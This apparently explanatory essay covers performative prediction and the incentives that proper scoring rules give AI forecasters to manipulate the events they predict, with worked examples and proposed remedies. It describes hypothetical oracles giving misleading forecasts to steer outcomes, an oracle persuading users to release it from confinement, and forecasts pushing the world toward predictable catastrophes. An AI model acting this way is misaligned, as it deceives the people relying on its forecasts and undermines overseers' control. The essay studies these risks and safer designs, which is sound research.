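# Incentives to manipulate in ideal forecasters and in forecasters trained by gradient descent

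## How a forecast can change its own score

A prediction is performative when it changes the chance of the event it describes. When a navigation service announces a clear road, drivers take it and the road fills up, so the forecast is self-negating. A video site that expects a visitor to like a clip shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the recommendation is self-fulfilling. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field. As early as 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

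AI forecasters have made this a practical problem. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People act on such forecasts. Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting startup Mantic, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use its system to make trading decisions, and he thought it was "probably already" having a small effect on markets. The problem also interests safety researchers, some of whom proposed "oracle AI", a system that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own, as a safer design than an autonomous agent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein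 and colleagues, 2023) points out that an oracle can still influence what it predicts if people listen to it, so how its developers score it matters a good deal.

### Networks, losses, updates and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a forecasting system, the network takes in a question, usually with background text, and outputs a probability or a passage of text containing one. Developers train the network by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number computed from the output and the actual outcome that is larger when the output was worse. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient update shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this many thousands of times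 on new examples.

A toy forecaster with one parameter, its report p, illustrates gradient descent. Let p be 0.40 and let the loss be (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The slope of this loss is 2(p − y). If the event happens, the slope is −1.2, and an update with a step size of 0.01 raises p to 0.412. If it does not happen, the slope is 0.8 and p falls to 0.392. An event that happens four times in ten therefore produces four increases of 0.012 for every six decreases of 0.008. These cancel, so p hovers around 0.40. Each update uses only the outcome that occurred and the slope at the current report, without comparing all possible reports to choose the best.

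Many forecasters are language models, and developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which increases a reward, whereas ordinary supervised training reduces a loss. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes question answering as a one-step reinforcement learning problem, in which the policy generates a response and receives a reward for it, and training aims to maximize the expected reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model with 14 billion parameters reads a prompt about a future event, states a probability p, and receives the reward −(p − y)² once the outcome y is known. The policy may answer the same question with 0.35 on one attempt and 0.45 on the next, and a policy-gradient update makes the better-scoring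 attempts more likely. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that reinforcement learning may change the steps a system takes to reach its answer as well as the answer itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning fits outputs to labelled targets.

### Why an honest report normally scores best

The loss (p − y)² is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not play. To see why it works, suppose the event has chance q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected loss is

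q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The squared gap (p − q)² is zero only when the forecaster reports q. The rest of the expected score, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.0475 for a 95 per cent chance, and 0 for a certainty. A forecaster with no influence on q cannot change this term, so it gets its best expected score only by honestly reporting q.

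The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. The slope of its expected value is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again is zero only at p = q. The penalty for confident mistakes is much larger than under the Brier score. If a forecaster reports 0.01 for an event that then happens, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and about 4.6 under the logarithmic score.

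*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster who believes the chance is q expects no smaller penalty from any other report than from q. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a larger expected penalty. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but many natural-looking rules are not even proper. Under the absolute error |p − y|, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.40 expects a loss of 0.48 from reporting 0.40 and only 0.40 from reporting zero. This forecaster minimizes expected loss by rounding every forecast to 0 or 1.

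Proper scoring rules are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two large public forecasting platforms, Good Judgement Open and Metaculus, evaluate forecasts with the Brier and logarithmic scores respectively. The cross-entropy loss used to train large language models to predict text is the negative of the logarithmic score, so these models also learn from a proper rule before anyone gives them a forecasting question.

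### When the chance depends on the report

All of this takes for granted that q stays put while the forecaster chooses p. If people react to the report, it does not. The response function f describes the reaction: f(p) is the true chance of the event once the forecaster has reported p. Putting f(p) in place of q gives the expected Brier loss of a forecast with influence,

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

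Both terms of the loss now depend on the report. The forecaster can lower the loss by bringing its report closer to the event's probability, which is ordinary forecasting skill, or by making the event less uncertain.

A report p is a fixed point if it is true once the forecaster has made it, so that f(p) = p. Morgenstern in effect doubted that public forecasts could have one. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 with an argument that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell as a drawing exercise. The report runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting chance runs up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. A continuous response function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point is accurate.

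If f, the event's chance as a function of the report, has a jump, there may be no accurate report. Suppose the chance is 0.8 after any report below 0.5 and 0.2 after any report of 0.5 or more, so every report is wrong. If a forecaster picks 0.49 or 0.50 by a fair coin toss, the event will happen about half the time, so the reports are about right on average although each one is far off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a related general result. For any f, a learner can efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass a list of statistical tests, fixed in advance, up to a small error.

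A forecast that affects its outcome can be accurate without getting the best expected score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, has a term for each property. A forecast is performatively stable if it has the best expected score when the outcomes it produces are held fixed. It is the performative optimum if it has the best expected score when its effect on the outcomes is also counted. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. The optimum is generally not one of them. When reports have no influence, the stable report, the optimum and the ordinary honest forecast are the same.

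### A misreport: the linear example

If a forecast of p makes the chance of an event f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p, then every ten points added to the forecast add four points to that chance. The formula is also a weighted average of an underlying chance of 0.40 (weight 0.6) and the forecast (weight 0.4). Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this pattern drift and suggests inflation as an example, since people who expect prices to rise buy early and so push prices up.

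The fixed point solves p = 0.24 + 0.4p, which gives 0.6p = 0.24 and p = 0.40. Its expected loss is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240. For the optimum, insert f into the loss and collect terms:

L(p) = 0.2p² − 0.08p + 0.24.

The slope of the expected loss, 0.4p − 0.08, is zero at p = 0.20. After a report of 0.20, the true chance is 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32, and the expected loss is 0.12² + 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.0144 + 0.2176 = 0.232. Chan's general formula for the best report under drift also gives 0.20 when his model's penalty for failed audits is set to zero.

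The forecaster therefore does best by misreporting, giving 20 per cent for an event that has a 32 per cent chance given that report. The twelve-point error adds 0.0144 to the expected loss, but the low report also moves the event's chance further from one half, which subtracts 0.0224. If the underlying chance were above one half, the forecaster would do best by reporting too high a chance. The incentive to misreport disappears when the underlying chance is one half, but Chan proves for this family that switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove it.

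The gain appears only if the calculation includes the forecast's effect on the event. Suppose a forecaster has been reporting 0.40, the event has happened 40 per cent of the time, and an analyst tests a forecast of 0.20 on that record. Its loss is 0.2² + 0.24 = 0.28, worse than the 0.24 for reporting 0.40. But switching to 0.20 would lower the actual loss to 0.232, because the forecast changes how often the event happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performance into learning (doing well on the data as they stand) and steering (changing the data so that doing well is easier). Going from 0.40 to 0.20 loses 0.04 on learning and gains 0.048 on steering.

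### A self-fulfilling forecast: the threshold example

Now suppose the chance is 0.30 after any report below 0.60 and 0.95 after any report of 0.60 or more. This could happen with a venture that most backers avoid when the published forecast is below a certain level and nearly all of them join when it is above that level. Despite the jump, this response function has two fixed points. A report of 0.30 is accurate once made and has an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. A report of 0.95 is also accurate once made, and its expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 is the lowest available. The table compares reports from both examples.

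| Example | Report p | True chance f(p) | Squared gap | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |
| Linear | 0.20 (optimum) | 0.32 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| Linear | 0.40 (fixed point) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| Threshold | 0.30 (fixed point) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.210 |
| Threshold | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.0841 | 0.2100 | 0.294 |
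| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.170 |
| Threshold | 0.95 (fixed point and optimum) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The report of 0.95 is a fully self-fulfilling forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton, whose definition *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes, used the term for a belief that is false at first but leads to behaviour that makes it true. A forecaster who reports 0.95 here is not lying, though. In the linear example, an observer who collected all the occasions on which the forecaster said 20 per cent would find that the event happened 32 per cent of the time, and would know that something was wrong. In the threshold example, the same check would find no discrepancy. Perdomo makes the general point that performative forecasts can match outcomes so well that an onlooker would credit the forecaster with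 foresight and not suspect any influence.

The incentive to misreport also varies greatly in size. Misreporting cuts the loss by about 3 per cent in the linear example, while moving the report from 0.30 to 0.95 cuts it by 77 per cent in the threshold example. As the report rises from 0.30, however, the loss first increases steadily to nearly 0.30, then drops when the report reaches 0.60.

The score does not depend on whether the predicted event is good or bad. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, the probability of a run is a smooth function of the forecast, and the two are equal at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The expected Brier losses at these points are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster who chose among these accurate reports by score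 alone would therefore avoid 0.60 and have no preference between 0.10, where the bank is probably safe, and 0.90, where it probably suffers a run.

Manipulation is harder to define in the threshold example than in the linear one. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, so 0.20 is dishonest in the linear example, while 0.30 and 0.95 are both honest in the threshold example. Chan counts any departure from the underlying probability as manipulation, but concedes that this definition becomes unclear when every possible report changes the probability, because the forecaster then cannot avoid influencing the outcome.

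### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes the incentives a score creates from how a learner responds to them. Its running example is a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that they are easier to predict. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. The training procedure reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt the behaviour more often than by chance; otherwise the incentive is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

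If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the rest away. The incentive may stay hidden if the recommender's training doesn't account for how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not act on it, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another change improves its score more. Krueger and colleagues note that the behaviour can also occur incidentally when the incentive is hidden. In the threshold example, a forecaster whose first reports happened to be around 0.90 could settle at 0.95 even if its training did not favour the influential report over the other one. A single run that ends at 0.95 is therefore poor evidence that training revealed the incentive.

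If a question resolved before training began, f is flat because the network's report can't change the recorded outcome, so the network has no incentive to steer it. This is true of the questions behind *AlphaBet* (2026) and the 2,000 Metaculus questions from 2024 in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions, where the reward arrives after the event, so f could have a slope if anyone acted on the reports in the meantime.

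Even when an incentive to manipulate is present, the performative optimum depends only on f and the scoring rule, which give 0.20 for the linear example and 0.95 for the threshold example whatever kind of forecaster is used. Whether training reaches that optimum depends on the reports the network starts from, the reports it tries along the way and what each update computes from the outcomes. Optimal-policy analysis predicts a trained system's behaviour from what would maximise its training objective, so it assumes that training reaches the optimum or comes close to it. In the linear example, it predicts that the network will report 20 per cent for an event with a 32 per cent chance. But the toy forecaster's updates would push its report up from there and balance only at 40 per cent, where the report matches the event's chance.

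## The case that training will find the manipulative optimum

People who expect trained forecasters to manipulate think the performative optimum is a better guide to a powerful system than the toy forecaster's small updates. Their argument, in its strongest form, has four steps:

1. The training objective rewards influence over the predicted event.
2. Training selects for whatever the objective rewards.
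3. Stronger training ends closer to the objective's optimum.
4. So the optimum predicts how a powerful trained forecaster will behave.

Mathematicians can prove or refute the claim that the objective rewards influence, and the proofs are good. The claims about training have much less support, and some of the writers who made the argument famous did not assert those claims.

### Who argues this way

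Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model an oracle as an agent that gives whichever answer brings it the most reward. They assume that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it from confinement, and that release brings the maximum reward, so the oracle always gives such an answer. They describe these assumptions as deliberately pessimistic, because nobody knows how powerful or persuasive future systems will be. A design that is safe with an ideal manipulator should also be safe with a weaker one. They use this optimum to test designs and don't predict that training will produce it.

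Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system records it, waits for the event and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads its answer. The oracle therefore can't raise its reward by influencing people, and its best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody sees it.

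One experiment trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, and the network learned only from forecasts that were kept hidden. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. For that company, the only forecast that comes true once published is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones. This design removes the incentive to manipulate because the network predicts what profits would be if its forecast stayed hidden, which is not the question most users have in mind. Since the network could not reduce its training error by influencing profits, the experiment gives no evidence on whether it would have done so given the opportunity.

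An oracle that answers in sentences can influence people in more ways than one that states a number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may word its answers in ways that make them come true. Someone who asks about future risks usually wants a warning that leads people to prevent the harm, which would stop the answer from coming true.

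Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the argument to large language models, which they regard as predictors of the world that produced their training text. If investors trade on a model's forecast of a share price, a forecast of decline causes a sell-off, which lowers the price. Even a model that maximises only the accuracy of its current prediction does best by making a forecast that nearly guarantees its own outcome. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this favours bad outcomes, because very predictable worlds are seldom good. For example, dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People might refuse to act on a forecast that looks catastrophic, but their refusal would only shift the incentive towards predictable futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast.

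They qualify the argument by noting that historical training data give a model no reason either to account for its influence or to ignore it, since the data contain no case in which its forecast should have changed the outcome and did not. What the model does when people start acting on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises. They add in a footnote that they do not assume models will generally maximise predictive accuracy, only that this is plausible and would be dangerous. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is more pessimistic and holds that an oracle blind to the effects of its own predictions is unlikely to arise by default.

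### Why influence pays under every strictly proper rule

The mathematical case comes mainly from Oesterheld and colleagues. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when the event's chance really is p, with higher scores better. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at one half. Every strictly proper rule has a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) G, and where G is smooth its slope determines the rest of the rule:

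S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

This is the expected score of reporting p when the chance is q. For a fixed p it is the straight line that touches the curve G at p. Such a line lies below a bowl everywhere else, which is why the honest report wins when q stays put. If the report moves the chance, f(p) replaces q, and the slope of the expected score becomes

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The first product rewards moving the report towards the truth. The second, the reward for influence, is the rate at which the report changes the chance times the rate at which the score improves as the chance changes. At a fixed point, f(p) − p is zero, so only the reward for influence is left. Unless that is also zero, the forecaster can gain by moving its report away from the fixed point.

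Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that probability is the only fixed point but some other report scores better. To construct it, they start with a response function that makes the event's probability equal whatever the forecaster reports. The expected score is then a strictly convex function of the report, so some report scores higher than the chosen probability. They then shift the response function very slightly towards the chosen probability, which makes it the only fixed point but changes the scores too little to remove the other report's advantage.

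For example, suppose that reporting p makes the event's chance f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, whose only fixed point is 0.40. Reporting 0.40 has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Reporting zero makes the chance 0.04 and the expected loss 0.04. A fixed point of one half can also have a higher expected loss than another report, although the Brier score's reward for influence is zero there. With f(p) = 0.9p + 0.05, the expected loss is 0.25 for reporting one half and 0.05 for reporting zero.

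These response functions could be unusual, so Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an f drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves. They find that, with probability one, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and optimal. A fixed point is a place where the curve crosses the diagonal, and it can be optimal only if the curve is exactly flat there or the crossing is exactly at the bottom of the bowl. A random curve has probability zero of meeting either condition.

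The theorem does not cover the threshold example, where 0.95 is both accurate and optimal, because the response function there is exactly flat on each side of the jump. Suppose instead that above 0.60 the chance rose by half a percentage point for every ten-point increase in the report, and was still 0.95 at a report of 0.95. The best report would then be 0.975, while the event's chance would be about 0.951. The theorem is about exact optimality, and the misreport it guarantees may be this small or smaller.

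### How large the misreport can get

Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the error of the best report directly:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score, the last ratio is p − ½, which reproduces the twelve-point error of the linear example: 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.12. If the best report is 0 or 1, the same expression gives an upper limit on the size of the error.

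Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this limit for any number of outcomes. With two outcomes and the Brier score, if the slope of f is at most L in absolute value, the error is at most L/2. For example, if each percentage point of change in a forecaster's report moves the event's probability by 0.01 percentage points, the report will differ from that probability by at most half a percentage point.

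The distance from a report to the fixed point can be much larger than the report's error. When L is below 1, the distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the linear example this bound is 0.12/0.6 = 0.20, which equals the actual distance from 0.40 to 0.20. The bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. When f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, the forecaster that reports zero has an error of 0.04, but its report is 0.40 from the only fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule this distance can be arbitrarily close to its maximum.

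In numerical calculations of the best reports, with two outcomes and straight-line response functions, the worst error matched the theoretical limit for every slope up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.2, the worst error is ten percentage points. For example, if the response function is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p, the best forecaster reports that the event is impossible, and it then happens one time in ten. Above a slope of 0.5, the worst error shrinks because the response function gets closer to the diagonal, f(p) = p, and most reports come nearly true.

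The five-outcome experiment used 1,000 random linear response functions, minus 52 whose computation took more than two minutes. The error for each case is the square root of the sum of the squared errors on the five outcomes. It averaged 0.100, and the middle half of cases lay between 0.042 and 0.138. An error of 0.1 roughly corresponds to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152.

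Errors above five or ten points were therefore common, but the random functions give forecasts a great deal of influence over events, which few real forecasts have. For example, a forecast that is certain of one outcome and a forecast that is certain of another lead to unrelated sets of probabilities. The errors also come from a calculated optimum, and the simulations involved no trained network.

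A forecast's influence on the outcome can move the best-scoring report towards one half as well as towards 0 or 1. Chan models this with an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's voters at home. In his formula, a report of one half leaves the underlying chance unchanged, while a report of 0 or 1 makes the race a coin toss. If the underlying chance is 0.90, reporting 0.90 lowers it to 0.64. A report of about 0.78 is accurate, because it matches the chance that results from it. But the best report under the Brier score is about 0.70, which gives the favourite an 83 per cent chance of winning. That report understates the favourite's chance, but it scores better than the accurate one because it makes the election easier to predict.

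### Whether a better scoring rule removes the incentive

Chan tries to prevent misreports by adding a penalty for failed audits that grows with the distance between the report and the underlying chance. In his models, no such penalty, however heavy, makes honesty optimal unless the underlying chance is 0, one half or 1. The penalty is smallest at the honest report and barely rises for a tiny misreport, so the gain from influence outweighs it. Heavier penalties do bring the best report closer to honesty. Chan gets full honesty by giving the forecaster a constant score and relying on the audit alone to deter misreports. He concedes that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm, and that his audit assumes some knowledge of the probability the forecaster was supposed to supply.

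Oesterheld and colleagues find a remedy for events with two outcomes. The error of the best report is the slope of f times G′/G″, so the designer wants a G whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. If G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, and a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. In the linear example, K = 40 moves the best report to 41.7 per cent, which gives the event a 40.7 per cent chance.

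The drawback of this rule is that its stakes vary enormously with the probability. With K = 40, it penalises a small misreport nearly 500 million times as heavily when the chance is 75 per cent as when it is 25 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a model trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes are low, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars at one probability and a few cents at another. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, because keeping errors below a small limit requires the slope of G to grow by at least a fixed factor over each short stretch of probabilities, and the growth compounds.

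Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also prefers some accurate reports to others. In the bank-run example, a rule that grows with the probability of a run favours the accurate report of 90 per cent over the accurate report of 10 per cent. A designer could reverse this by exponentiating the probability of no run instead, but would have to know in advance which outcome to prefer.

With three or more outcomes the remedy fails, because for a given limit on the slope of f, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best report's error stays below a certain level. As the limit is lowered, that level shrinks no faster than in proportion to it.

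The exponential trick doesn't carry over to three outcomes, for a geometric reason. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep errors small in every direction, the surface must curve sharply in every direction relative to its steepness. Its contour lines must then bend as tightly as small circles, so none can be long. This is impossible, because some contour must divide the triangle in half, and a contour that does so can't be short.

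Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, instead ask the forecaster to predict the outcome under each possible response to the forecast. In their example, a government imposes social distancing if and only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. As long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice, the correct pair of forecasts does not depend on what the forecaster says.

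The incentive to manipulate survives, however, because the forecaster can now influence which choice people make. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets. A decision maker chooses between two actions with success chances of 50 and 25 per cent and takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20 per cent for the first action, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the false report, because the decision maker never takes the first action. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general in this setting by constructing cases where accurate forecasts lead people to choose the option that is harder to predict.

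Two changes to the scoring have been proposed to remove the incentive to manipulate. If the decision maker can assign a value to each outcome, the forecaster's score can be the value of the outcome that occurs, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse action score higher. Otherwise, the score can be based only on an estimate of the squared gap between the forecast p and the event's chance given that forecast, f(p), leaving out the event's uncertainty. For n outcomes that followed the same forecast, the estimate is the squared difference between p and the observed frequency r, minus r(1 − r)/(n − 1). On average this equals (p − f(p))², so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event easier to predict. The estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't be used for a one-off event such as an election.

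In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) has two or more forecasters compete, and rewards each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. An event that is easier to predict then raises a forecaster's score and the others' average equally. Hudson proves that, when the forecasters know the true chances and the decision maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action, honesty is an equilibrium and every equilibrium leads to the best action. All these repairs change the objective, so none weakens the claim that ordinary proper scoring rewards influence.

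### From the objective to the trained network

The best argument that training selects for influence is that when people read a forecast before the event, the recorded loss includes the effect of their reaction. In the linear example, a network that reports 0.20 records a lower average loss than one that reports 0.40. Any process that keeps whatever records the lower loss will favour the first network, and neither the network nor its developers need to understand why it scored better.

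Prediction's simplicity as an objective may strengthen this case. Hubinger and colleagues think this simplicity makes a model easier to align with prediction than with most other goals, and they count that as a reason for hope. If they are right, training is also more likely to produce a system that maximises forecast accuracy, the kind of forecaster the theorems describe.

Stronger training might also lead a forecaster to influence the events it predicts, because other ways of lowering the loss run out. Once its reports match an event's chance given all the available information, it can lower its loss further only by influencing the event.

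The strength of this incentive in a real network depends on the slope of f, because the gain from a small influence shrinks roughly with the square of that influence. In the linear example, with a slope of 0.4, the best misreport gains 0.008. With a slope of 0.04 it would gain less than 0.00002. A developer comparing the recorded losses of the honest report and the misreport would need about 5,500 resolved questions for each to distinguish a gain of 0.008 from luck at two standard errors. At the smaller slope, the developer would need more than 200 million. In the threshold example the gain is 0.16, and a few dozen questions would be enough to detect it. A forecaster with modest influence could therefore remain honest and still score very close to the manipulative optimum.

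### The objection that no gradient runs through the world

The toy forecaster's update treats the outcome y as fixed, so the average change it makes to the report is proportional to f(p) − p, the part of the slope formula that rewards accuracy. The other part, f′(p)G′(p), is missing because the update doesn't differentiate through people's reactions to the forecast. According to this objection, gradient descent won't follow the incentive to influence outcomes, even if the objective rewards influence as much as the theorems prove.

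Hudson illustrates the difference with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. One type of patient dies 90 per cent of the time without the extra care and 20 per cent of the time with it. Gradient descent never settles, because frequent deaths push the prediction up when it is below the threshold and frequent survivals push it down when it is above. The toy forecaster would hover around 70 per cent, and about two patients in seven would get the extra care. An optimal predictor would always predict exactly 70 per cent, so no patient would get extra care and 90 per cent would die. Its expected loss would be 0.13, the lowest possible.

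Hudson accepts that developers may never run a gradient through the effects of a prediction, and lists four ways in which manipulation could arise regardless:

- **Search.** The model may compare candidate predictions by their expected score, either because developers built it to do so or because it learned to. If its comparison includes people's reactions, the effect of the forecast enters through the model's own calculation.
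- **Other selection pressures.** Population-based training copies the settings of the best-scoring runs, and economic competition rewards the firms whose systems score best. Both act on recorded results, which include the effects of influence.
- **Generalisation.** A model that learned only from historical data may meet, in use, a world that reacts to its forecasts. This is the gap that Hubinger and colleagues left open.
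- **Other training methods.** Developers may build powerful models by some process that does not use gradient updates.

Hudson presents these as possibilities and does not estimate their likelihood. Search requires a model that scores its own candidate forecasts and can foresee how people will react to them. Selection pressure requires differences in score large enough to distinguish from luck. Generalisation may or may not lead to manipulation, as Hubinger and colleagues say. The appeal to other training methods does not answer the objection for forecasters trained by gradient descent alone.

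Whether training pushes a forecaster toward the manipulative optimum of its objective depends on whether the updates reflect the forecast's effect on the outcome. Gradients that pass through simulators or learned world models could reflect that effect, and so could selection among whole models. Whether stronger training gets closer to the optimum depends on when policy-gradient methods provably reach the best policy, and on whether training ever tries the influential forecast. Evidence on whether more capable forecasters converge on manipulative forecasts is also relevant here. The last step is to infer a forecaster's behaviour from the optimum, and one objection is that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. Experiments test this inference directly by giving trained systems the chance to influence what they are scored on.

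## The case that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal

Predicting a trained system's behaviour from the optimum of its objective assumes that a system trained on reward will act to get reward. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition is about choices, so a system can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

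A forecaster would face the same choice if it could either receive a perfect score for a forecast it never made or make an accurate forecast that nobody would score. Turner expects that reinforcement learning generally will not produce systems that choose the perfect score, although he allows that reward may become a secondary aim.

### What reward does in an update

For a forecaster that answers one question at a time, a policy-gradient update has the form

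change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(p).

Here π(p) is the probability the policy gave to the report p it just sampled, and ∇ log π(p) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes that report more likely. The baseline is a typical reward, such as the recent average. A report becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it.

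Suppose the policy reports 0.35 or 0.45 with equal chance, and the event happens. The rewards under the Brier score are −0.4225 and −0.3025 respectively, or −0.06 and +0.06 relative to their average. If the policy has one adjustable number for each report and the step size is 1, one update raises the chance of reporting 0.45 from 50 to 51.5 per cent, whichever report the policy sampled.

Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier on the step. The training program computes the reward after the network has answered and does not give it to the network as an input. A network could therefore learn to make good forecasts without representing reward internally.

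Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded act. Someone who enjoys a pizza may have set out thinking that the shop was nearby and that seeing friends would be fun, and the reward makes those thoughts more likely to guide them next time. Reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Turner accepts that strengthening such thoughts could turn someone into a reward optimizer, but sees no reason to expect this of most systems. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the system must want.

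### Why Turner expects other aims

Turner argues that selecting networks for high reward need not produce networks that aim at reward, because training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but that is not their overriding aim. This comparison shows that selecting for an outcome doesn't always produce agents that aim at it, but not how often this happens with AI systems.

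He also thinks a capable agent would have a reason to avoid becoming a reward optimizer. Suppose a person trains an AI to put away rubbish by pressing a button that triggers an update whenever the AI succeeds. These updates strengthen the computations that get rubbish put away. If the AI later understood the button and pressed it itself, the update would strengthen button-pressing instead. An AI that works towards tidy rooms would foresee that this would make it tidy less, so it would leave the button alone. This argument needs an agent that already has a settled aim and can predict its own updates, which is a lot to assume of a network early in training.

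Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will reach the best policy, under conditions that amount to trying everything. Turner points out that a person who met those conditions would have to travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. People don't do this because nothing forces them to try every drug. An AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner argues that a learner does not seek rewards it has never obtained, because no update has strengthened the behaviour that would obtain them.

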